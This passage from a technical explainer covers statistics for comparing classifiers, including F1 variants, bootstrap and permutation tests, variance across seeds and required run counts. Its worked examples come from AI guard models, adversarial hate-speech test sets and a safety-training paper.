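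The paper defends the fixed cut-off by arguing that people who deploy a guard model often don't know the share of unsafe texts, which they would need to tune the cut-off. That is a good reason for claims about the models as delivered. A claim about how well they can distinguish safe from unsafe texts requires choosing both models' cut-offs by the same rule, on data separate from the test set.

A cut-off tuned at one class balance can also work poorly at another. Garg and colleagues chose the cut-off for DiffMean, a simpler detector, to maximise F1 on validation data in which a third of the Qwen3-8B responses were harmful. On the WildGuard test data, where a sixth were harmful, DiffMean flagged 25.5% of safe responses and had an F1 of 0.525. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, its F1 would have been 0.70 if a third of the test responses had been harmful.

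### Which average?

The hypothetical guard model from the first section had 240 true positives, 40 false positives, 60 false negatives and 660 true negatives. A paper could report any of these figures for it:

| Score | How to compute it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Binary F1 | F1 with "unsafe" as the positive class | 82.8% |
| Binary F1, other class | F1 with "safe" as the positive class | 93.0% |
| Macro F1 | Plain average of the two | 87.9% |
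| Weighted F1 | Average weighted by class size | 89.9% |
| Micro F1 | F1 from counts added up over both classes | 90.0% |

Micro F1 equals accuracy when each text has exactly one label, because every error is a false positive for one class and a false negative for another. The accuracy formulas therefore apply to it. Opitz points out that weighted F1 isn't monotonic, so an additional wrong answer can raise it.

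There are also two formulas for macro F1. The one in the table computes F1 for each class and averages the results. The other averages precision and recall separately over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020), an overview, uses the second formula.

Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, prove that the second formula never gives a lower score than the first and can give one up to 0.5 higher. The difference is large when a classifier has high precision and low recall on one class and the reverse on another. Suppose it gets 100 texts right in each of two classes but also puts 10,000 texts from the second class into the first. F1 is about 0.02 for each class, so the first formula, which averages the two, also gives about 0.02. The second formula gives 0.505, because each class has a perfect score on either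 precision or recall, which raises average precision and average recall to 0.505.

For the guard model above, the two formulas differ by less than 0.1 points. In simulations with ordinary classifiers and uneven classes, Opitz and Burst found differences of up to 2 points, larger than many published leads. They also constructed a case in which making a classifier more biased towards one class raised its score from 0.50 to 0.55 under the second formula but lowered it from 0.49 to 0.48 under the first. They recommend the first formula and ask researchers to at least state which one they used.

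### Bootstrapping an F1 gap

The bootstrap works for all these versions of F1 because it recomputes the score from each resampled set. The program resamples items as it does for accuracy, but it also keeps each item's true label. It then counts each classifier's true positives, false positives and false negatives in every resampled set, computes both F1 scores and records the difference. The middle 95% of the differences form an interval for the gap.

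If the test set's designers fixed the number of safe and unsafe texts, the resampling program should draw from each class separately. If items share a template, it should draw whole templates rather than individual items. For an average F1 over several datasets, it should resample within each dataset, recompute every F1 and then average them.

Suppose classifier A catches 82 of 100 unsafe texts and classifier B catches 80, and each raises 20 false alarms on 100 safe texts. A's F1 score is then 1.2 points higher. Suppose also that six unsafe texts are caught only by A and four only by B, and that each classifier raises five false alarms that the other doesn't. The standard error of the F1 gap is then about 2.3 points, the 95% interval runs from roughly −3 to 6 points, and B scores higher in about three in ten resampled test sets.

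Published totals are rarely enough for this calculation. TRACE's lead of 3.4 points over Kelp has a standard error of about 1.1 points if the two detectors' errors overlap as much as their totals allow, and about 2.1 points if their errors are unrelated within each class. The lead is clearly significant in the first case but not in the second. A reader needs both detectors' predictions for each response to find out which case applies.

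### A lead of 0.08 points

LLaDA-Guard's claim to the best overall F1, in the *Safety Reconstructed* comparison of September 2026, depends on a lead of 0.08 points over WildGuard. The overall score is the plain average of six F1 scores:

| Dataset | LLaDA-Guard | WildGuard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 77.55 | 70.60 | +6.95 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 75.13 | 72.58 | +2.55 |
| XSTest | 88.77 | 94.55 | −5.78 |
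| SafeRLHF | 93.01 | 92.41 | +0.60 |
| BeaverTails | 82.19 | 84.09 | −1.90 |
| XSTest-Response | 92.81 | 94.74 | −1.93 |
| Average | 84.91 | 84.83 | +0.08 |

Each model leads on three datasets, and the large differences nearly cancel out. WildGuard would lead by 1.3 points without ToxicChat, and LLaDA-Guard would lead by about the same amount without XSTest. One of the paper's additional experiments leaves out SafeRLHF, and WildGuard would lead by 0.02 points on the remaining five datasets. The average weights every dataset equally, regardless of size, which is a legitimate choice, but other reasonable choices reverse the ranking.

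The error from sampling test items is also larger than the lead. The researchers used 1,000 prompt-response pairs from SafeRLHF. If half are unsafe, LLaDA-Guard's F1 on this dataset has a standard error of about 0.8 points. This alone gives its six-dataset average a standard error of 0.14 points, before counting sampling error from the other five datasets. The paper reports neither confidence intervals nor results from repeated training runs.

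A classifier's settings can also change its F1. LLaDA-Guard hides a random part of the text and measures how well it can reconstruct the hidden words under the labels "safe" and "unsafe". On validation data, its F1 varied by up to about three points depending on the share of words hidden and the number of repetitions.

The order changes again on AUPRC, where Qwen3Guard 8B has the highest average at 94.06, while WildGuard has 92.73 and LLaDA-Guard 92.66. The evidence supports a tie between LLaDA-Guard and WildGuard on overall F1. Their results on individual test sets are more informative. LLaDA-Guard did better on ToxicChat and WildGuard on XSTest, though even those gaps need confidence intervals.

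### F1 and ranking measures across seeds

Garg and colleagues, in their October 2026 paper, also trained TRACE's detector with three seeds. These are the means and standard deviations for Qwen3-8B, in percentage points. Average precision is a way of estimating AUPRC:

| Dataset and output | F1 | False-alarm rate | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, finished response | 83.8 ± 0.39 | 3.5 ± 1.27 | 97.5 ± 0.09 | 89.8 ± 0.58 |
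| WildGuard, during writing | 83.6 ± 0.62 | 3.3 ± 1.03 | 97.5 ± 0.13 | 90.1 ± 0.65 |
| S-Eval, finished response | 93.0 ± 1.12 | 6.1 ± 2.79 | 98.4 ± 0.08 | 98.6 ± 0.02 |
| S-Eval, during writing | 93.1 ± 1.05 | 5.9 ± 2.16 | 98.3 ± 0.08 | 98.6 ± 0.08 |

On S-Eval, the false-alarm rate varied a lot across seeds, while the ranking measures hardly changed. This would happen if a new seed mainly shifted the detector's confidence relative to the fixed cut-off of 0.5. F1 varied less than the false-alarm rate, probably because a detector that flags more safe responses also catches more harmful ones.

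F1 varied more than AUC in all twelve combinations of language model, dataset and output. It varied more than average precision in ten, and the two exceptions are the WildGuard rows above. The largest standard deviation of F1 was 2.86 points, for responses by Llama-3.1-8B.

How well a measure separates two detectors depends on the gap between their scores relative to the standard deviation, so a small standard deviation doesn't help if the gap is just as small. On finished WildGuard responses by Qwen3-8B, Kelp's F1 of 83.9 is within one standard deviation of TRACE's mean. Its AUC of 98.0 is half a point above TRACE's, which is about five standard deviations. The evidence that Kelp ranks these responses better is therefore stronger than the evidence that it has a higher F1, although Kelp's own variation across seeds is unknown.

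Averaging over seeds also changes some of the paper's main results, which come from a single seed. On finished responses from another model, InternLM3-8B, TRACE has an F1 score of 72.0 in the main table, 2.9 points behind Kelp's 74.9. TRACE's mean over three seeds is 74.3, which is 0.6 points behind. Even with the single seed, TRACE has higher average precision than Kelp on the same responses, at 81.4 against 79.8.

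These standard deviations come from three runs that used the same hyperparameters and the same "codebook" of 800 recurring activation patterns, which TRACE learns first. Repeating the whole procedure, including learning the codebook, could produce more variation.

### Macro F1 over four rounds of hate speech

*Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020), an older study, reports F1 with standard deviations for test sets that people wrote against a series of models. Twenty trained annotators wrote 41,255 entries over four rounds, 54% of them hateful. The first target model, M1, was a RoBERTa classifier trained on 468,928 entries from 11 existing datasets. Annotators saw its answers in real time and tried to fool it. After each round, the researchers trained a new target on the old and new data.

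In the first round, annotators wrote whatever they liked. From the second round on, half of each round consisted of contrast sets, which annotators made by changing an entry just enough to reverse its label, without seeing a model's answers. In the last two rounds, they based their entries on real hateful content found online. Other annotators checked the labels, and experts reviewed disputed entries. The test sets also contain entries that failed to fool the target model, unlike those of Adversarial NLI. About half of each test set came from annotators who had written none of the training entries.

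Vidgen and colleagues trained each target model five times. These are the means and standard deviations of macro F1:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 44.8 ± 1.1 | 54.4 ± 0.5 | 66.1 ± 1.0 | 60.9 ± 0.4 |
| M2 | 90.2 ± 1.4 | 66.1 ± 0.7 | 62.9 ± 1.3 | 60.9 ± 1.6 |
| M3 | 91.4 ± 1.3 | 77.1 ± 1.3 | 77.0 ± 0.5 | 74.8 ± 0.9 |
| M4 | 92.0 ± 0.6 | 78.0 ± 0.9 | 75.9 ± 0.6 | 76.0 ± 1.0 |

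M3 scores at least 11 points higher than M2 on each of the last three rounds, far more than the variation between runs. M2's 45-point lead over M1 on the first round also far exceeds that variation, but annotators wrote that round to fool M1, and M2 then trained on entries from the same round. M1 leads M2 by 3 points on the third round.

M3 and M4 are much closer. M4 leads on three rounds and trails on one, and every gap is about one point or less. The standard deviations measure only the variation between training runs. Each test set has about 1,000 entries, so a score of 76 also has a sampling error of about 1.3 points from the choice of entries, and averaging over five runs doesn't remove it. The contrast sets could increase this error, because an entry and its altered version are not independent.

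## Testing whether a gap between two training methods exceeds the noise

The hate speech classifiers M3 and M4 scored about a point apart, and either retraining or a new sample of test entries could have shifted their scores by that much. Researchers have to account for both sources of error together before claiming that one training method is better than another. Several tests account for some of this error and one accounts for nearly all of it, but each needs more runs than most papers report.

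### The run part and the item part

Suppose researchers train each of two methods $k$ times, test every run on the same $n$ items and compare the two average scores. The variance of the gap between the averages is approximately

$$\text{Var}(\text{gap}) \approx \underbrace{\frac{s_A^2+s_B^2}{k}}_{\text{run part}} + \underbrace{\frac{\omega^2}{n}}_{\text{item part}}$$

$s_A$ and $s_B$ are the run-to-run standard deviations of the two methods, and $\omega$ is the standard deviation, over items, of the difference between the share of A's runs that are right on an item and the same share for B. Adding runs shrinks the run part of the error, but the item part shrinks only when researchers add independent items, so a test set built from templates needs a clustered standard error for that part. Sellam and colleagues prove that the error of an average over seeds and items splits into these two parts,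 plus a remainder that becomes negligible as the numbers of seeds and items grow.

The claim determines which part is needed:

| Claim | Part of the error that counts |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint A beats checkpoint B on texts of this kind | Item part, from these two checkpoints' answers (McNemar's test) |
| A's method beats B's on these exact items | Run part |
| A's method beats B's on texts of this kind | Both |

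As an illustration, take the standard deviation of 1.51 points that Zhou and colleagues measured for BERT-base on HANS, use it for both methods, and assume that the item part alone has a standard error of 1.0 point:

| Runs per method | Standard error from runs | Total standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.4 | ±4.6 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | ±3.1 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 1.2 | ±2.4 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 1.0 | ±2.0 |

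Going from 10 to 100 runs per method narrows the margin by less than 0.4 points. Doubling the number of independent test items with 10 runs per method would narrow it slightly more, with no extra training.

### One run of each method

The item part disappears if the claim covers only the existing items, but the run part is still large when each method has one run. For two single BERT-base runs on HANS, the run part has a standard error of 2.1 points (see the table), so 95% of such pairs differ by at most 1.96 × 2.1 ≈ 4.2 points. This limit is 10.4 points on the numerical part of the Stress Test, where BERT's standard deviation is 3.76, and 0.7 points on MNLI. If a published lead is below these limits, retraining one method would often produce a gap of that size.

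A significance test on the test items doesn't protect against this. When Reimers and Gurevych compared a method with itself, such a test reported a difference far more often than the expected 5% of the time. Many researchers hope to avoid the problem by training several models and submitting only the one with the best development score, so Reimers and Gurevych tested that as well. They picked the best of 50 runs for each side and compared the two winners. They also compared averages over 25 runs, using a test on the run scores instead of the items. Both sides were always the same method:

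| Task | Single runs | Best of 50 | Averages of 25 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event detection (ACE 2005) | 34.5% | 29.1% | 4.7% |
| Names in English news | 31.0% | 21.7% | 5.2% |
| Splitting sentences into phrases | 18.4% | 15.8% | 4.6% |
| Event detection (TempEval 3) | 10.7% | 9.4% | 4.7% |

Choosing the run with the best development score helped only a little, because a high development score is partly luck. The rank correlation between development and test scores was between −0.02 and 0.42, depending on the task. On ACE event detection, two models with the same development score could easily differ by 3.7 F1 points on the test set. Choosing from more than about 50 runs did not improve results further.

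Averaging over more runs shrank the gaps at about the rate the formula predicts. On the same task, 95% of the gaps between two single runs were below 4.32 points. For gaps between two averages of 5, 10 and 20 runs, the limits were 1.93, 1.39 and 0.97 points. The formula, which divides 4.32 by the square root of the number of runs, gives 1.93, 1.37 and 0.97.

### How many runs a comparison needs

For a given true gap $\delta$ and the same standard deviation $s$ in both methods, the number of runs per method that gives 80% power at the 5% significance level is about

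$$k \approx \frac{2s^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

BERT's standard deviation on HANS is 1.51 points, so detecting a true gap of 1 point takes 2 × 1.51² × 7.84 ≈ 36 runs per method. With the standard deviation of 3.76 points, detecting a gap of 2 points takes about 56 runs per method. For a given standard deviation, halving the gap quadruples the number of runs needed.

The 1.96 is correct only if the standard deviation is known. Researchers usually estimate it from the same few runs, and the test then has to use a larger value from the t-distribution, which is 2.31 for five runs per method and 2.78 for three. Adding one run per method to the result of the formula roughly corrects for this. These are the smallest true gaps that a comparison would detect 80% of the time, with the correction included:

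| Runs per method | Deviation of 1.51 (HANS) | Deviation of 3.76 (Stress Test, numbers) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6 points | 11.5 points |
| 5 | 3.1 points | 7.6 points |
| 10 | 2.0 points | 5.0 points |

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain this kind of planning for reinforcement learning, where scores also vary a lot between seeds. They warn that a statistical test's real error rates can differ from the calculated ones when the scores violate its assumptions.

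The plan of 36 runs also depends on an estimated standard deviation. Zhou and colleagues used ten runs, and their estimate is compatible with a true standard deviation on HANS of about 1.0 to 2.8 points. The number of runs needed could therefore be anywhere from 17 to about 120. The formula also leaves out variation from the choice of test items. If that variation has a standard error of 1.0 point, we cannot reliably detect a true gap below 2.8 points on new texts, however many runs we use.

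### What counts as another run

A method's score depends on the seed, the training data and the hyperparameter search. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured the variation from these sources in five tasks, including BERT on the standard datasets SST-2 and RTE. They varied one source at a time, 200 times each, and ran 20 independent hyperparameter searches with each of three search methods.

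Redrawing the data produced the most variance, and new starting weights usually produced less than half as much. Repeating the hyperparameter search produced about as much as new starting weights, so a comparison that tunes each method once and then varies only the seed misses a source of variance of similar size. Redrawing the data changed both the training and test examples. The resulting variance closely matched the binomial formula for accuracy, so much of it probably came from which test examples were drawn.

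Bouthillier and colleagues recommend varying as many of these sources as possible from run to run, because averaging reduces only the error from sources that differ between runs. Suppose the choice of training examples and the seed independently affect a score, with standard deviations of 1 and 1.5 points. The average of 25 runs on the same training examples has a standard error of √(1² + 1.5²/25) ≈ 1.04 points. If every run also draws new training examples, the standard error is √((1² + 1.5²)/25) ≈ 0.36 points. The ideal procedure also repeats the hyperparameter search for every run. In their experiments, searching once and varying everything else came closer to that ideal than varying fewer sources did, and took 51 times less computation than the ideal.

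### Welch's t-test and permutation tests

In the invented example from the first section, classifier A scored 71.2% and classifier B 69.8%. Suppose these are now averages over five runs of each method:

- A: 66, 70, 72, 73, 75
- B: 67, 69, 70, 71, 72

Welch's t-test, which Reimers and Gurevych used for the averages of 25 runs, divides the gap by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar{A}-\bar{B}}{\sqrt{s_A^2/k_A + s_B^2/k_B}} = \frac{1.4}{\sqrt{11.7/5+3.7/5}} \approx 0.80$$

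The p-value is about 0.45, and the 95% interval for the gap is roughly −3 to 6 points. The test assumes that the runs are independent and the scores roughly normal, but it doesn't require the two methods to vary equally. A reader can compute it from any paper that gives the mean, standard deviation and number of runs for each method.

Failed runs break the second assumption. Suppose an older method scores 83.6, 83.9, 84.1, 84.4 and 57.0, and a new one scores between 85.6 and 86.4 in all five runs. The average gap is 7.4 points, but the failed run makes the standard error so large that Welch's t-test gives a p-value of 0.24, even though every run of the new method scored higher than every run of the older one.

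A permutation test makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. If the two methods were the same, the labels "A" and "B" on the ten scores would be arbitrary. The test divides the scores into two groups of five in all 252 possible ways and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the observed one. In the example with the failed run, this happens in 2 of the 252 divisions, so the p-value is 0.008. In the example comparing 71.2 with 69.8, it happens in 128, so the p-value is 0.51.

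The low p-value in the first of these cases is evidence that the methods' scores are distributed differently. It is weaker evidence that their averages differ, because the older method's average depends on how often it fails, and one failure in five runs leaves that rate very uncertain. Permutation tests also have little power with few runs. Three runs per method can be divided in only 20 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10 and even a large gap can't be significant at the 5% level. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a related test for paired runs, needs at least six pairs to reach that level.

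Comparing runs in pairs can greatly reduce the training needed if the runs in each pair share something that affects the score. Sellam and colleagues took 25 pretrained BERT models and trained each one further on text with swapped pronouns to reduce gender bias. Bias ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 before this step and from 0.0 to 0.4 after it. These ranges overlap, but most individual models improved, and a paired analysis found an average reduction of 0.162 (p = 0.001). Giving two unrelated methods the same seed numbers doesn't create pairs of this kind, because a seed need not affect both methods similarly.

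### Almost stochastic order

Which method looks better sometimes depends on whether one compares the mean, the median or the best run. *deep-significance* (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2022) repeats an example from a 2019 paper by Dror and colleagues, which compared two training algorithms, Adam and RMSprop, over thousands of runs of a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. Adam had the higher mean accuracy (92.2% against 91.9%) and the higher minimum, but RMSprop had the higher median (93.5% against 93.2%) and the higher maximum.

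Dror and colleagues proposed comparing whole distributions with a test called almost stochastic order. One method is stochastically larger than another if it is at least as good at every quantile, meaning that its worst runs are at least as good as the other's worst runs, its median at least as good as the other's median, and so on. Real methods rarely meet this condition, so the test measures how badly they violate it:

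$$\varepsilon = \frac{\text{squared quantile differences where A is behind}}{\text{all squared quantile differences}}$$

$\varepsilon$ is 0 if A is ahead everywhere and 1 if B is. In the invented example, pairing the sorted scores gives differences of −1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 points, so $\varepsilon$ = 1/(1 + 1 + 4 + 4 + 9) ≈ 0.05. But five runs are a small sample, so the test resamples the scores to get an upper confidence limit for $\varepsilon$, and A counts as better only if that limit is below a threshold. Dror and colleagues' framework permits any threshold up to 0.5. In simulations, Ulmer and colleagues found that 0.2 gave an acceptable balance between false alarms and missed differences.

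In those simulations, the test gave no more false positives than the t-test, the bootstrap and the permutation test, and its false positive rate fell as the number of runs grew. But it missed more real differences. Ulmer and colleagues think this is a good trade-off for research, and recommend the test when scores have an unusual or unknown distribution. When the distribution is known, they prefer a test designed for it.

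Another drawback for robustness claims is that $\varepsilon$ gives little weight to small violations even when they occur among the worst runs, which may matter most to someone who can train only once. In the example, A trails B only at the lowest quantile, where A's worst run scored 66% and B's scored 67%.

### The probability that one method beats the other

Bouthillier and colleagues propose a criterion that is easier to interpret, the probability that a run of A scores higher than a run of B. For unpaired runs, this can be estimated by comparing every run of A with every run of B and counting each tie as half a win. In the invented example, A wins 17 of the 25 comparisons, or 68%. They suggest accepting A as a meaningful improvement only if the probability reaches 75%. Reimers and Gurevych define superiority similarly but only require a probability above 50%, which even a negligible improvement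 would satisfy given enough runs.

If both methods' scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation $s$, a probability of 75% corresponds to a gap of about 0.95$s$. With BERT's standard deviations, that is 1.4 points on HANS, 3.6 points on the numerical set and 0.2 points on MNLI. Because the threshold depends on how much scores vary between runs, a gap of 0.2 points on MNLI would pass even though it may be useless in practice, while a valuable gain of 3 points on the numerical set would not. The estimate of 68% comes from only ten runs, so it also needs a confidence interval.

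### Resampling seeds and items together

All of these procedures use one score per run, so they cover only the run part. The Multi-Bootstrap of Sellam and colleagues covers both parts. It starts from a table with a row for each test item and a column for each seed, and repeats these steps, perhaps 1,000 times:

1. Draw as many items as there are in the test set, with replacement.
2. Draw as many seeds as there are runs, also with replacement.
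3. Compute each drawn run's score on the drawn items, and average over the runs.
4. Do the same for the other method on the same items, and record the gap.

If the runs are paired, step 4 uses the same seeds for both methods. Otherwise it draws the second method's seeds separately. The share of resampled gaps below zero is the p-value for the claim that the first method is better.

In one experiment, Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of using the swapped-pronoun text. One applied it in a short extra stage of pretraining and the other used it throughout. Each had 25 pretrained models, and the test measured gender bias over 60 occupations. Using the text throughout lowered the bias score by a further 0.064:

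| What the bootstrap resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

A researcher who counted only the variation between runs would have reported a clear improvement. The combined formula explains most of the change in the p-value. If we add the two variances implied by the separate p-values, we get a predicted p-value of about 0.10, which is fairly close to 0.132 given that the score is a correlation rather than an average.

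The proof for the bootstrap covers only averages such as accuracy. Sellam and colleagues expect it to work for AUC and some other measures too, but they haven't proved it, and F1 is not among their examples. On HANS, the program should also draw whole templates instead of single items. With few seeds, the bootstrap underestimates the part of the standard error that comes from variation across runs, by about 11% with five seeds and 18% with three.

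Often only one checkpoint from the older method has been published. Sellam and colleagues then treat its score as fixed and check where it falls relative to the interval for the new method. This can support the claim that the new method usually beats that checkpoint, but not that it beats the older method in general, because no other runs of the older method are available.

### Common errors

Many papers report a score as "71.2 ± 1.5" without saying what the second number is. With ten runs, a standard deviation of 1.51 corresponds to a standard error of 0.48. If both methods have this deviation and the gap between them is 1.4 points, $t$ is 2.07, just short of significance. Mistaking the standard deviation for a standard error gives a $t$ of 0.66, and mistaking the standard error for a standard deviation gives 6.6.

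Checking whether error bars overlap can hide a significant gap or make an insignificant one look significant. If two independent averages have the same known standard error, the gap between them is significant at the 5% level once it exceeds 2.8 standard errors. Their 95% intervals stop overlapping only at 3.9, so a significant gap can have overlapping intervals. Bars that extend one standard error either side of each average stop overlapping at 2.0, so a gap between 2.0 and 2.8 isn't significant even though the bars don't overlap. Bars drawn separately for each method also don't account for any pairing of runs or items. It is better to plot an interval for the gap itself.

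Testing on many sets and reporting only one makes chance findings more likely. If two equally good methods are compared on twelve independent adversarial sets at the 5% threshold, there is a 46% chance of at least one significant difference and a 26% chance of at least one that favours the new method. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.4% for twelve tests. The correction is simple, but stricter than necessary when results on different sets are related. Ulmer and colleagues' software applies it automatically when comparing more than two methods. It works only if researchers count all the sets they tried, including those they left out of the paper.

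A nonsignificant result does not show that two methods perform equally well. As Ulmer and colleagues stress, a p-value is not the probability that two methods are the same. If method A is truly 1 point better and both methods have a standard deviation of 1.51 points across runs, a comparison with five runs each has only about a 15% chance of detecting the difference.

An equivalence test is the right way to show that two methods are about equal. The researchers first choose a margin, the largest gap they consider unimportant. They then check whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within that margin in both directions. Suppose the margin is 1 point in either direction, the observed gap is 0.2 and the standard deviation is again 1.51. With ten runs per method, the interval runs from −1.0 to 1.4, so equivalence is unproven. With 50 runs per method, it runs from −0.3 to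 0.7, and the researchers can say that the methods are equivalent to within a point.

### Detectable gaps and useful ones

The margin in an equivalence test has to be based on the classifier's intended use, and so does any judgement that a gap is large enough to matter. For example, if a guard model checks a million prompts a day, of which 10,000 are attacks like those in the test set, one more percentage point of recall stops 100 more attacks a day. If the model with higher recall also flags an additional 0.1% of harmless prompts, it blocks 990 more of those a day. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which can't be determined by running more seeds.

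A real difference between methods can also matter little to someone who trains only once. If method A is 1 point better on average and both methods have a standard deviation of 3.76 points across runs, a single run of A beats a single run of B only 57% of the time. They would gain more from training several classifiers and testing each on suitable new examples than from switching methods.

### Margins and seed spread in DACE

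In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to a language model that writes responses, not to a classifier. DACE trains the model to refuse harmful requests while a second model learns to disguise them. Yu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with DACE using three seeds and compared it with three runs of an older method, MAGIC. One MAGIC run was the published one, and they trained the other two themselves.

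On a set of 2,000 disguised requests, the model gave unsafe responses to 19.7% after MAGIC and 6.9% after DACE. The difference of 12.83 points is far larger than the standard deviations of 1.55 and 0.70 points. Welch's test gives a p-value of about 0.001, which remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 17 measures checked. On one measure of instruction following, the methods differed by 0.11 points with standard deviations of 0.70 and 0.37, and Yu and colleagues call this difference noise.

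The paper compares each difference with the larger of the two methods' standard deviations. With three runs per method and equal deviations, a difference must be about 2.3 times the deviation to be significant, so this rule needs a fairly high threshold. The paper describes its main safety margins as one to two orders of magnitude larger than the spread across seeds, but the four it lists are only 3 to 10 times the larger deviation. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, DACE leads by 2.78 points, or 2.5 times the larger deviation. The paper treats this lead as real, but its p-value is about 0.03, which would not be significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

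Yu and colleagues also conclude from the 0.11-point difference that the safety training doesn't harm instruction following, but three runs per method are weak evidence for that. The 90% interval rules out a deficit of more than about 1.2 points relative to MAGIC, but not a smaller one.

The 12.83-point gap also depends on which model judges the responses. Qwen3Guard, the guard model that decided which responses were unsafe, had also supplied the reward during DACE's training. Yu and colleagues had two other models judge the responses from one run of DACE, and compared the results with the MAGIC paper's published figures for the same judges. The gap was 21 points with WildGuard as the judge, but only 0.5 points, or about ten requests out of 2,000, with GPT-4o. Comparing the gap with the spread across seeds could not have revealed this dependence on the judge, because the same judge had scored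 every run.

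## Whether variation between runs is noise or a finding, and what to report

Significance tests count variation between runs as error to average out. Some researchers object that the variation is a result, because a user gets the classifier from one run, not the average. Others point out that some of the variation comes from testing on a limited number of examples, so runs with different scores may be equally good. Which view is right depends on the claim and the test set. On adversarial sets made of similar items, most of the variation reflects real differences between classifiers, so a paper should report every run's score as well as the average.

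### The case for averaging

A claim about a training method covers every run the method could produce, so one run's score matters only as evidence about the other runs. An average over several runs is better evidence, as Reimers and Gurevych found when they compared a method with itself.

Researchers agree less about what to average over. In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Steven Bethard considers it risky to compare methods by varying only the seed, because the resulting classifiers are a small and biased sample of those a method can produce across its settings. He recommends varying all the hyperparameters from run to run, much as Bouthillier and colleagues do. An average over seeds alone is still valid, but it compares the methods only at the settings the researchers chose.

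### The case for looking at single runs

A company deploys only one checkpoint of a classifier, and that checkpoint may perform much better or worse than average. BERT's accuracy on subject-object swaps in HANS ranged from 0% to 66%, and the jailbreak detector MTK caught anywhere from none to all of the prompts from one kind of attack.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind compared many designs of probe for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. One version had a weighted test error of 2.50%, but they continued with another at 2.64% because the first had much wider error bars.

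The worst run's score matters most to someone who trains a model once and has no suitable test, for example because the attack doesn't exist yet. Someone who can test a checkpoint before using it needs that checkpoint's score instead.

The lowest score is also a poor statistic to compare across papers, because it falls as the number of runs grows. BERT's accuracy on the lexical overlap items where the shortcut fails averages 28% across runs, with a standard deviation of 12 points. If scores follow a bell curve, the lowest of three runs would average about 18%, and the lowest of ten about 10%. A better statistic is the share of runs that fall below the score a user requires, with a confidence interval. Even if none of ten runs falls below that score, the result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

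### How to separate test noise from real differences

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets and Distributions*, asked whether runs with higher test scores are really better. He trained an image classifier 60,000 times, changing only the seed. The accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. He then split the 10,000 test images in half. The quarter of the runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, so their lead on the first half was almost entirely luck.

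This happens when errors on different items are independent across runs. One image was classified correctly in 36.2% of runs and another in 60.7%. If the two results were independent, both would be correct in 0.362 × 0.607 = 21.97% of runs, and the actual figure was 21.83%. A run's total is then like the result of many separate coin tosses, so a run that does well on some items is no more likely than other runs to do well on the rest.

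Jordan uses this to estimate how much accuracy would vary between runs on an unlimited number of examples from the same source. From the actual variance of accuracy across runs, he subtracts the independent term, which is the variance that accuracy would have if errors on different items were unrelated. He then rescales the result slightly. With $N$ items, and $C_i$ equal to 1 when a run gets item $i$ right and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

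$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{N}{N-1}\left(\text{Var}(\text{Acc}) - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{Var}(C_i)\right)$$

For the image classifier, it gives a standard deviation of 0.033 points instead of 0.15.

Jordan also fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each on the paraphrase task MRPC, which has 1,725 test examples. The third column below is calculated from his figures:

| Model | Standard deviation on the test set | Part due to the limited test set | Standard deviation on unlimited examples |
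|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| BERT-large | 2.24 | 0.83 | 2.08 |

The limited test set adds about 0.8 points of variation to both BERT-base and BERT-large. This is nearly all of BERT-base's variation, and most of its runs are about equally good at the task. BERT-large's runs differ in how well they do the task, probably because some of them failed in training, as some did in Mosbach and colleagues' experiments.

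### On adversarial sets, most of the variation is real

Apart from the factor $N/(N-1)$, which is almost 1 for large test sets, Jordan's estimate is the covariance term that Zhou, Nie and colleagues computed for BERT-base in 2020. Their figures therefore show how much of the variation would remain with unlimited items of the same kind:

| Test set | Standard deviation on the test set | Standard deviation on unlimited items | Share of variance that remains |
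|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (standard) | 0.24 | 0.16 | 44% |
| Stress Test, spelling | 0.28 | 0.15 | 29% |
| Stress Test, negation | 0.65 | 0.63 | 94% |
| HANS | 1.51 | 1.51 | over 99% |
| Stress Test, numbers | 3.76 | 3.74 | 99% |

With only ten runs, the shares for MNLI and spelling are rough estimates. But on HANS and the numerical set, sampling noise from the test items is clearly too small to explain the variation.

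For HANS, "items of the same kind" means more sentences from the same 30 templates. To find out whether a good run would also do well on new templates, we can apply the formula to whole templates instead of single items. HANS has five lexical overlap templates where the shortcut fails. Across McCoy and colleagues' 100 runs, accuracy on them had standard deviations of 17, 18, 14, 15 and 1 points. If the results on the five templates were unrelated, their average would have a standard deviation of

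$$\frac{\sqrt{17^2+18^2+14^2+15^2+1^2}}{5} \approx 6.4 \text{ points}$$

The actual figure was 12 points. With $N = 5$, the formula gives √(1.25 × (12² − 6.4²)) ≈ 11 points for new templates of this kind. A run that rejects one misleading overlap therefore tends to reject others. The estimate is rough because McCoy and colleagues wrote the five templates by hand rather than drawing them at random.

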